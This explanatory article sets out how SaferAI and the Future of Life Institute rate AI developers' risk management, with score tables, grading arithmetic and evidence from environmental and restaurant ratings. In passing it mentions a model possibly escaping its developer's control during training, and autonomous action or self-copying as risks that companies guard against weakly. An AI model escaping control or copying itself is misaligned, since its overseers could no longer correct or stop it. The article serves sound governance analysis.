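# Third-party risk management ratings of AI companies: how they are made, who could use them and whether they work

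## What a risk management rating of an AI company is

A risk management rating of an AI company is a score or grade that an outside organisation publishes for how well the company handles the dangers of the models it builds. The companies are developers, firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral that train the most capable AI models. The raters are mostly non-profits and university groups. Recent grades are low. Three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed in the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), though a failing grade carries no fine and does not block any product. The best overall grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

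Grading risk management requires a standard for doing it well. SaferAI, the French non-profit behind the other main rating, based its standard on industries with decades of experience managing risk.

### How older industries manage risk

Risk management follows much the same routine in aviation, nuclear power and banking. People list what could go wrong and decide how much risk is acceptable. Engineers or managers then choose measurable warning signs and the safeguards that must be in place when each sign appears. Someone who does not answer to them checks that all this is done. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to apply this routine to AI.

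In aviation, the regulator, rather than each company, sets a specific number for acceptable risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure (one that rules out continued safe flight and landing) per billion flight hours. For a single plane flying nonstop, that would be less than one in about 114,000 years.

Nuclear and aviation engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how dangerous a design is. They draw event trees, which start from a fault such as a burst pipe and branch into its possible consequences, and fault trees, which start from a disaster and work back to the failures that could cause it. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of each scenario and compare the resulting risk with the acceptable level.

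Banks and listed companies have the most developed systems for checking risk management. The manager who owns a risk makes the decisions about it, while a separate chief risk officer advises and raises objections. A board committee oversees senior management, and internal auditors report to that committee rather than to the managers whose work they inspect. Companies listed in the United States must also hire an outside auditor for their accounts. Campos and colleagues insist on this independence because they think risk processes can quickly come to exist only for show if nobody checks them regularly.

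Not all of this applies directly to AI. An aircraft becomes dangerous once it flies, but Campos and colleagues think a model could escape its developer's control while still in training. Older industries also learned a lot from their accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, doubt that AI developers can rely on learning this way, because some of the potential harms, such as an AI-assisted biological weapon, may be irreversible. They conclude that developers have to settle more in advance than airlines did.

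### Risk tolerance, risk indicators and control indicators

Three terms cover much of what raters look for, and Campos and colleagues link them in an invented example. Suppose a developer decides to accept less than a 1% chance per year that its model causes $500 million of damage through cyberattacks. This is its risk tolerance, the most risk it says it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. The developer cannot observe that chance directly, so it tests the model on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. It decides that if the model scores 60%, the developer's security must be at level 3 on a scale of protection against model theft. The score is a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of how dangerous the model is. The security level is a key control indicator, a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works.

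Any two of these three numbers determine the third. For example, once the developer has set the tolerance and the trigger score, there is a minimum level of security that keeps the risk within the tolerance. If the developer cannot reach that level, Campos and colleagues want it to pause development until it can. They also point out that few safeguards exist against the worst risks. In practice, then, the main thing a developer can adjust is how capable it lets the model become.

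The weak point is the link between a test score and real damage. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts in several rounds, asking, for example, which hacking task a model would have to master before a criminal gang's chance of getting malware into a large American company rose by ten percentage points. They admit that such links are still hard to establish.

In the post introducing its first ratings, SaferAI defended putting numbers on these risks anyway. It argued that a developer that names a dangerous level of capability, and the safeguards to go with it, has already chosen a risk tolerance, even if only implicitly. SaferAI gave the example of two people arguing over whether Anthropic's safeguards are good enough. One fears a disaster with more than a million deaths. The other puts the odds at 5% and considers that acceptable. Further testing of the model would not settle the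 argument, because they partly disagree about how much risk to accept. SaferAI also cited nuclear power, where the early estimates were poor, but making them drew in outside critics and the methods improved. The precedent only partly fits, because the nuclear industry refined its numbers together with regulators, and AI developers in 2024 had no comparable regulator.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

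Raters can only grade what they can see, which is mostly a developer's safety framework, its published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

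Most of the others followed safety commitments that the UK and South Korea secured from sixteen companies. The UK government announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The companies promised to be open about their approach to safety and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Those without a framework were to publish one by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Four more companies signed later.

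By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now Z.ai. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. In its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute was still telling these four companies to publish a full framework.

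A typical framework lists a few capabilities that would be dangerous and sets out what the developer will do when a model comes close to having one. For example, the version of Anthropic's policy that METR examined has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, eleven cover protecting the model from theft, and only eight set conditions for halting development. Pause commitments, which are promises to stop development or release when safeguards fall short, could require a bigger sacrifice from a developer than any other part of a framework. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues found that no developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance of the kind they describe.

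Frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. Developers that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must supply one to the EU's AI Office.

### Ratings, tests, audits, certificates and legal findings

A risk management rating grades a company's procedures and does not test its models, but the two are easily confused. Chow (2024) had to correct *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, his TIME article on SaferAI's first ratings, on this point. SaferAI's researchers had graded the companies' own procedures for red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its flaws, but had not done any red teaming themselves.

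A rating assesses the company that made a model, while a model-level test measures how a particular model behaves, for instance how often users can trick it into giving forbidden help. The two overlap a little, because the Future of Life Institute counts benchmark results among its evidence. Still, a company whose current model behaves well may have no plan for the next one, and a model may be easy to trick even if the company has planned carefully.

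Auditors read a company's confidential papers, question its staff and check whether it does what it says. SaferAI, by contrast, reads only the published framework. The Future of Life Institute also uses a questionnaire, but the answers are still the company's own account. Stelling and colleagues concede that, without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a careful company with thin documents from a careless one with good documents.

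A certifying body decides whether an organisation meets a set standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management, and the organisation normally applies and pays for the certificate. A rater instead places companies on a scale, without needing them to apply. The scale may go down to F, but a company doesn't need a passing grade to sell its products.

Only a court or a regulator can make a legal finding, and that finding may well conflict with a rating. SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. A developer could score badly because its framework is weak, yet owe no fine because it followed that framework fully. A more ambitious framework would score better but contain far more commitments that the developer could violate.

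### The schemes

Five efforts to score AI developers come up repeatedly, and they do not all measure the same thing.

- Autumn 2023: fifteen researchers scored the safety policies of six companies, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge published the result. It was a single rapid review, not a series.
- Since 2023: a team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton has run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers how much developers disclose and not how safe they are. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes 100 indicators and thirteen companies. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, present this as the third edition of an annual effort.
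- Spring 2024: one person with no funding and no affiliation launched AI Lab Watch, which scores developers on actions that would make AI safer. Its owner redid the content from scratch in 2025, and whether it stays current depends on that one person's time.
- October 2024: SaferAI published its first ratings, of six companies on a scale from 0 to 5. It has since changed its method and now scores the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. It still updates the ratings.
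- December 2024: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, brought out the first AI Safety Index, with grades from a panel of seven experts for six companies. The July 2026 edition is the fourth. It covers nine companies and ranges well beyond frameworks, into matters such as current harms and the treatment of whistleblowers.

Other assessments appear occasionally. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) mentions a separate risk management assessment from UC Berkeley in April 2026.

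The 2023 exercise was simple enough to show what goes into a grade. On 27 October 2023, shortly before hosting an international summit on AI safety, the British government published 42 practices that it thought leading AI companies should follow. Six companies released their safety policies the same day at its request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the list and gave 2 points where a company met a practice, 1 where it may have met it and 0 where it did not, for a maximum of 84 points. At least two people checked each score. Anthropic came first with 82%, a B on the reviewers' scale. Google DeepMind and Microsoft had 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%, which was an F.

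Some of those points reflect the list's wording more than the companies' practices. All six companies met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", and the reviewers suspected that the wording was too broad to distinguish between them. Anthropic lost marks on data controls mainly because, as far as the reviewers could tell, it had misread the government's question as being only about users' data. The choice of criteria affects scores even more, so percentages from different schemes can't be compared. Two years later Anthropic came first again, this time in SaferAI's rating, with 34%. Its policy had changed in the meantime, but most of the drop surely came from replacing a government's list of good practice for AI companies with criteria that SaferAI adapted from aviation and nuclear power.

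Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues hoped the comparison would set off a race to the top. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, described a more modest purpose in 2024, telling Chow that the ratings were there "to fill a hole" as long as governments did no assessments of their own. SaferAI also wanted the ratings to be useful to policymakers, investors and deployers, the businesses and public bodies that build a developer's model into their own products or work.

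By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pause commitments. Axios took the Future of Life Institute's findings that month as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Raters had been grading these companies for years, but a rater cannot fine a company, search its offices or delay a release. Can a grade with no legal force change what a company does, either because the company cares about its mark or because a legislator, an investor or a customer acts on it?

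## How the two main ratings turn evidence into a score

A company can raise its SaferAI score only by rewriting its safety framework. Its grade from the Future of Life Institute depends on far more evidence, including benchmark results, lawsuits and whether the company answered a questionnaire. Seven experts decide how much each piece of evidence should count.

### SaferAI's criteria

Stelling and colleagues, the SaferAI team that scored the twelve frameworks, sort their 65 criteria into four dimensions, each of which makes up a quarter of a company's overall score.

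- Risk identification: how the company lists known dangers, looks for new ones and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company accepts, and which warning signs and safeguard levels it derives from that.
- Risk treatment: the safeguards themselves, and how the company checks that they keep working.
- Risk governance: who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and what outsiders get to know.

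Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion reads "Risk tolerance is at least qualitatively defined for all risks." To meet it, a company must explicitly state the most risk it will accept in each area, though it may use the same limit for several areas. The checklist suggests economic damage as the measure for cyberattacks and deaths for chemical and biological weapons. The tolerance can be a number, but it also "may be qualitative, e.g. a scenario."

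All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, although the criterion sounds easy to satisfy. Evidence that the Future of Life Institute gathered for its own rating helps explain the low scores. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but describes the acceptable chance of such harm only in words. xAI writes of a "non-trivial risk" of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but doesn't say what counts as trivial.

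SaferAI's researchers give each criterion one of seven scores.

| Score | What the researchers found in the framework |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the subject |
| 10% | A bare mention, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Signs that the company has started planning, but few details |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail and only minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including unusual cases |
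| 100% | The highest possible standard in every respect |

The steps are smaller at the two ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues think that telling no mention from a bare mention takes more precision than sorting the answers in the middle. Rating a subject "moderately addressed" instead of "partially addressed" raises the score from 25% to 50%, and they accept that reasonable people might disagree about which rating is right.

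SaferAI's researchers have only a company's framework to work from, so they score the company's description of its safeguards. A high score can easily be mistaken for proof of good practice. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) says a score of 100% means that a company has implemented its safeguards in an exemplary way. SaferAI's own definitions encourage this reading by repeatedly referring to "implementation".

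A company that makes vague commitments, such as "we may consider", scores lower than one that writes "we will", because outsiders can't predict what it will do or show later that it broke its word. Google DeepMind lost marks for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". For some criteria, a company can make up for vague promises by bringing in outside auditors to check what it actually does. It can also get full marks for rigorous testing by outsiders when its own staff do none.

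One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything for consistency between companies. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the team published the score, the passages it rests on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company that thinks a score is unfair can find the exact sentence it disputes. The published material runs to over 100,000 words and covers little more than 100 pages of frameworks.

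SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on all public documents, including research papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for now rating only companies' frameworks. First, a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a paper may describe something the company did once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper. If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic still does it, so the company gets no credit for it. Second, large companies publish more, which could inflate their scores. Third, model reports vary a lot in depth, even when they come from the same company.

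### A worked example

SaferAI's July 2025 scores for risk identification show how the weights work. Classifying known risks counted for 40% of the score, finding unknown risks for 20%, and risk modelling for 40%. Risk modelling means tracing step by step how a model could contribute to a particular disaster. Anthropic scored 30, 0 and 41 on the three parts, and Meta scored 13, 0 and 69.

Anthropic: (0.4 × 30) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.4 × 41) = 28.4, or 28%

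Meta: (0.4 × 13) + (0.2 × 0) + (0.4 × 69) = 32.8, or 33%

Figures such as 41 and 69 are not on the seven-step scale because each part is itself an average of smaller criteria.

Anthropic did more than twice as well as Meta on known risks and still finished behind. Meta's advantage was that it had written out concrete scenarios, such as an AI system breaking into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without human help. (Stelling and colleagues later gave Meta only 41% for risk modelling, which left it with 23% for the whole dimension, against 26% for Anthropic.)

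The same arithmetic shows how much a specific improvement would raise a company's score. Both companies scored zero on finding unknown risks. If either had published a structured process for this that was good enough for 50%, its score for the dimension would have risen by ten points and its overall score by 2.5, because the dimension is a quarter of the total.

### What the twelve frameworks scored

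Stelling and colleagues found a median score of 18%, and eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or less. No company reached 50% in any dimension.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
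| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Peer ceiling | 51% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% |

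These scores predate SaferAI's July 2026 update to its ratings. Anthropic's 34% is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

SaferAI helped to write G42's framework and then scored it third, above Meta's and Google DeepMind's. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and anyone who suspects favouritism can check the quotations behind G42's marks, but SaferAI's dual role is still awkward.

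The last row of the table is for an imaginary company. For each criterion, the researchers took the highest score that any of the twelve companies had earned, and applied the usual weights. The resulting score, which they call the peer ceiling, is 51%. This is nearly three times the median, so a typical company could raise its score a great deal by copying text that its competitors have already published. Critics can also point to the peer ceiling when a company calls a particular commitment impractical. But no company has made all of these commitments, and doing so might cost far more than making any one of them.

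The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. Of the twelve companies, only Anthropic documented a post resembling a bank's chief risk officer. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow such arrangements from older industries, so low scores here are harder to excuse than low scores in more experimental areas.

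Copying helps much less with risk analysis and evaluation. OpenAI already scores 28% there, the same as the peer ceiling, so adopting the best provision from every competitor would barely raise its score. None of the twelve frameworks contains the missing pieces, such as a stated probability of disaster that the company will accept.

No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that are not already on its list. Companies also have weak safeguards against losing control of a model, and mostly describe research they hope to do. Most companies give little reason for leaving a risk out. Cohere excludes the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously, arguing that studies of it are still immature, but it scored no more than 10% on the criterion for justifying exclusions.

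### How the AI Safety Index works

For the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains.

- Risk assessment (6 indicators): the tests a company has run on its current flagship models, and how far outsiders took part.
- Current harms (9): results on safety benchmarks, along with privacy, watermarking, past incidents and military use.
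- Safety frameworks (4): the same four dimensions that SaferAI uses.
- Existential safety (4): plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10): what the company discloses, which voluntary codes it has joined and how it behaves towards proposed AI laws.

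Most of the evidence was public, including news reports about things companies had not disclosed. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered before.

Completing the survey is itself one of the information-sharing indicators. Another is whether the company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company could manage its risks well and still do badly on both, because the first measures cooperation with the rater and the second measures agreement with a policy.

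The institute gave its evidence to seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, the founder of the youth advocacy group Encode. It also gave them a summary of Chinese regulation because it wanted them to consider why Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary promises than American ones. Part of the reason is that Chinese companies often adapt to draft laws and official standards instead.

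Each reviewer gave letter grades only in the domains that matched their expertise. They graded against absolute standards, but the institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could base a grade for current harms mainly on benchmarks and another mainly on lawsuits. The weighting can also differ between companies. Military use is one of the nine indicators for current harms, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral have all sought defence work, but according to the institute, the reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic.

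To calculate the overall grade, the institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each one in existential safety would count for about 4.2% of the overall grade and each one in information sharing about 1.7%.

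### The summer 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute published these grades in July 2026.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
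| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The Future of Life Institute's text doesn't match its table in two places. The text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but the table gives it a C. The text also says no company scored above a C- on existential safety, but the highest grade in the table is a D+. The table is more reliable, since the institute's two-page summary has the same grades.

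Existential safety is the weakest domain in either case. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leading companies, which scored above the rest mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate."

OpenAI came first in risk assessment, where two reviewers thought it had tested for the broadest range of dangers. But none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. In such a trial, researchers compare people with and without the model's help to see how much more harm those with help could do.

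Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for safety frameworks, though neither has published one, because reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. xAI got a D for its framework but failed on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of real people, including minors.

### Why the letters look harsher than the numbers

On the Future of Life Institute's scale, a B- is 2.7, a C+ is 2.3 and a C is 2.0. Anthropic scored 2.66, just short of a B-, and got a C+. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and got a C. The institute appears to treat each grade's value as the minimum score for that grade, though it doesn't state a rounding rule.

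Other published scores fit this rule. In the summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D for a score of 1.23, although that is closer to a D+, which is worth 1.3. In 2026, OpenAI received a C+ for risk assessment, although its score was closer to a B-, at 2.54 according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

The domain grades also suggest that the institute doesn't round to the nearest letter. Converting Anthropic's six letter grades back into numbers gives an average of 2.55, which is lower than its actual score of 2.66. The averages for the other eight companies are also lower than their actual scores. With rounding to the nearest letter, some would probably have been higher.

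Rounding to the nearest letter would have raised six of the nine overall grades. Anthropic would have had a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Only Mistral would have failed. Two of the edition's most quoted findings, that no company scored above a C+ and that three failed, therefore depend on treating grades as minimums, which is a legitimate choice.

The numerical scores are better than the letter grades for comparing companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C with scores 0.27 apart, while Alibaba Cloud and xAI were only 0.22 apart, yet one passed and the other failed.

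### What each method can and cannot see

The two raters cover different sets of companies. For SaferAI's ratings, Stelling and colleagues scored only companies that had published a framework, so Mistral and DeepSeek don't appear in their table. The Future of Life Institute chose companies for its Index mainly by how capable their models were. It counts the lack of a framework against a company and fails those that offer no evidence. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear in both ratings.

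The Index's reviewers can also consider whether a company's behaviour differs from its policy, at least when the behaviour becomes public. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers marked Meta down because it had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it and had suppressed dissent in other cases. SaferAI would have credited the policy and had no way to take that behaviour into account.

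SaferAI's ratings have the advantage that others can check them, because it publishes its weights and the reasoning behind every score. A company can see which sentence it would have to change to raise its score. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and some of the reviewers' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much a particular lawsuit or benchmark mattered to a reviewer, or whether a C combines the grades of two reviewers with opposite views.

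The two ratings are less independent than they look. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence supplied by SaferAI for its safety frameworks domain, though its own reviewers did the grading. When both ratings put Anthropic's framework first, their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would give.

Their standards differ too. SaferAI measures companies against what people would expect of an aircraft maker or a nuclear plant, and calls its benchmark aspirational. It gave Anthropic's framework 34%, which would be a clear fail in most schools, while the institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B- under the same four headings. Part of the difference may be because the reviewers read newer documents.

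Mistral objects that the Index can't capture safety measures taken by its customers, and told Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts like its own. Mistral releases its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so a business can adapt a model and add the controls it needs. The complaint has some merit for current harms, where one indicator is whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training. Preventing this is much harder once anyone can download the model. But the complaint doesn't explain Mistral's other grades. Mistral could publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy whether or not it releases its weights, and it promised a framework at Seoul.

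Neither rater can look inside a company, so the Future of Life Institute leaves out practices that companies rarely disclose, such as spending on protecting models from theft. SaferAI can score what a company promises about such protection, but Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good. So a company could earn a high score for a precise danger threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would not reach it.

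## The case that public grades change conduct, and evidence from other industries

Raters expect a company with a low grade to improve before the people it depends on, such as recruits, officials and customers, act on the grade. Economists have studied the same idea in restaurants, hospitals and polluting firms, where they could compare conduct before and after grades appeared.

### The argument from reputation

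Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) made the case for grading AI safety frameworks in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, at a time when only four developers had published one. They observe that many AI companies want to be seen as responsible, so a company with a poor grade may improve its framework and one with a good grade may try to stay ahead. If enough companies do this, standards rise across the industry, which they call a "race to the top". They think this is most likely when the grades are public and people regard the grading as legitimate.

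They also hope that grades will limit "safety washing", in which a company makes its framework sound better than it is. Most people lack the expertise to judge a framework themselves.

In SaferAI's more specific version of the argument, Stelling and colleagues point out that once one company has published detailed danger thresholds or hired outside auditors, its competitors can't easily call these steps impractical. They expect reputation to matter most where it affects hiring or a company's dealings with regulators. A detailed assessment also helps a company set priorities by listing the criteria it missed. Finally, outsiders struggle to tell a sensible revision of a framework from a weakening of it when there is no log of the changes and the reasons for them. A numerical score gives them a baseline, so they can at least see whether the score has fallen.

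Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios in July 2026 that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at AI companies. His evidence was that more than half of the companies had filled it in, after showing almost no interest at first, which he said "shows that they care." Tegmark has an obvious interest in the survey's success, and filling in a questionnaire takes little effort, especially when it earns credit in the Index. The response rate is good evidence that companies notice the rating but weak evidence that they do anything else differently.

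### The rubric of Alaga and colleagues

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung also proposed a way to grade. Their rubric has seven criteria, which they divide into three groups.

- Effectiveness: whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. The criteria are credibility, meaning the evidence that the measures work, and robustness, meaning how well the framework copes with surprises and failed safeguards.
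- Adherence: whether the company is likely to follow the framework. The criteria are feasibility, compliance and empowerment. Empowerment covers whether the staff responsible have enough resources, and whether the product team can interfere with them.
- Assurance: whether outsiders can check the other two. The criteria are transparency and external scrutiny.

Graders use 21 indicators to help them give each criterion one of six grades, from A to F. An A means that any further improvement would be marginal, and an F means that almost every part needs work.

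Alaga and colleagues suggested three ways to grade companies but did not grade any. The first is a survey of independent experts, preferably more than twenty. The second is a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and may then change their grades. The third is an audit with access to staff and confidential documents, which they thought would be particularly useful for four of the seven criteria: credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment.

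They advised against a single overall grade because an average can hide a fatal weakness. Take a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness and an A for everything else. If an A is worth five points and an F nothing, the average is 25 ÷ 7, or about 3.6, which falls between a B and a C. Yet a company could follow that framework perfectly without keeping anyone safe. As a possible remedy, they suggested multiplying the scores for the three groups:

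(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

A zero for effectiveness then produces a zero overall. The weights in this formula don't affect the ranking, because they multiply every company's result by the same amount. To make one group count for more, a rater would have to raise that group's score to a higher power. Both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute use averages, so a company can offset a failure in one area with good marks elsewhere.

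Alaga and colleagues conceded that their rubric contains no sample commitments, so a company with a D for robustness would know what to improve but not how. SaferAI's more detailed criteria largely solve that problem.

### What has to happen for a grade to work

The argument from reputation depends on a chain of four claims:

1. The company notices its grade.
2. Someone the company depends on cares about the grade.
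3. Improving costs the company less than the damage from a poor grade.
4. The improvement is real and not cosmetic.

Developers can improve a rating based on documents with little money or effort, but this makes it harder to tell whether the improvement is real. A developer can change "may" to "will" in a policy in an afternoon. Hiring internal auditors and letting them challenge a product launch would be much more expensive, but would probably do more for safety.

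The argument that a practice is feasible because a rival already follows it has a similar limit. If a competitor employs a chief risk officer, other companies can see that an AI business can operate with one. But a competitor's promise to pause development at some future danger threshold shows only that a company can make such a promise. Several developers have made promises like this and later weakened or dropped them.

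A business also has less reason to protect its reputation when its customers are unlikely to return. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie report in Choices, an agricultural economics magazine, that restaurants in areas with many tourists tend to have worse hygiene, and one explanation is that few of their customers will come back. AI developers have more reason to protect their reputations, because they need new recruits every year and deal with the same regulators repeatedly.

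### Environmental ratings

The closest parallel to an AI rater is KLD Research & Analytics, a private agency that rated American companies on their social and environmental conduct. Investors used its ratings, but it had no legal power over the companies. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, expected poorly rated companies to respond most, particularly if they could improve cheaply or had more to gain.

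Researchers used KLD's extension of its ratings to more companies to test whether ratings change conduct. Toffel, in *Shamed and Able*, an earlier version of the study, calls this a natural experiment. KLD decided when to expand, so companies that already planned to clean up could not choose that moment to seek a rating. The study covered nearly 600 American firms, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Social responsibility*, and those with poor initial ratings later improved their environmental performance more than the others did. Boston College's *How firms respond to being rated* adds that companies in highly regulated industries were also more likely to improve.

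A company with a bad record has more room to improve, whether or not anyone rates it, so KLD's ratings may not explain all of the improvement. A later study by Sharkey and Bromley helps because it included companies that KLD did not rate. It compared the annual toxic emissions, in pounds, of firms that KLD added between 2001 and 2004 with those of firms that stayed unrated. Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters* reports their finding that being rated prompted a response whatever the rating was. Shame over a poor grade therefore can't be the whole explanation, and some companies may behave differently simply because they know someone is watching.

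In *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, Sharkey and Bromley also argue that a company may respond more strongly to ratings when more of its peers are rated, and that even unrated companies may change their conduct. If so, AI is a promising field for raters, because the Index covers most of the companies a leading developer would regard as rivals.

A good rating can also weaken the behaviour it recognises. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes companies that gave less after a rating identified them as generous. The researchers suspect that managers disliked the extra scrutiny, and that a reputation for generosity conflicted with the dominant view that a company should maximise shareholder value. These companies had given more than the others for many years beforehand, so the drop was probably not just a return to normal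 after an unusually generous year.

This is a problem for the claim that someone the company depends on must care about the rating, because that person may want the opposite of what the rater wants. An AI developer whose investors mainly want faster releases could see first place in a safety ranking as a sign that it is being too careful.

### Restaurant hygiene cards in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade card in the window, and inspectors began issuing the cards on 16 January 1998. A score of 90 or more earned an A, one in the 80s a B and one in the 70s a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 received a card showing their numerical score.

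Inspectors had visited these restaurants for years, but customers hadn't seen the results. Before the cards, only about a quarter of restaurants were clean enough for an A, according to the article in Choices, and inspectors could not punish a restaurant for violations if it scored above 60.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records with tax data on restaurants' sales. Before restaurants had to post their hygiene grades, their revenue did not change when their hygiene did. Once posting was required, restaurants with an A took in 5.7% more than before, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. Revenue rose by about 0.7% for restaurants with a B and fell by 1% for those with a C. Customers evidently responded to the grades, which gave restaurants a financial reason to be clean.

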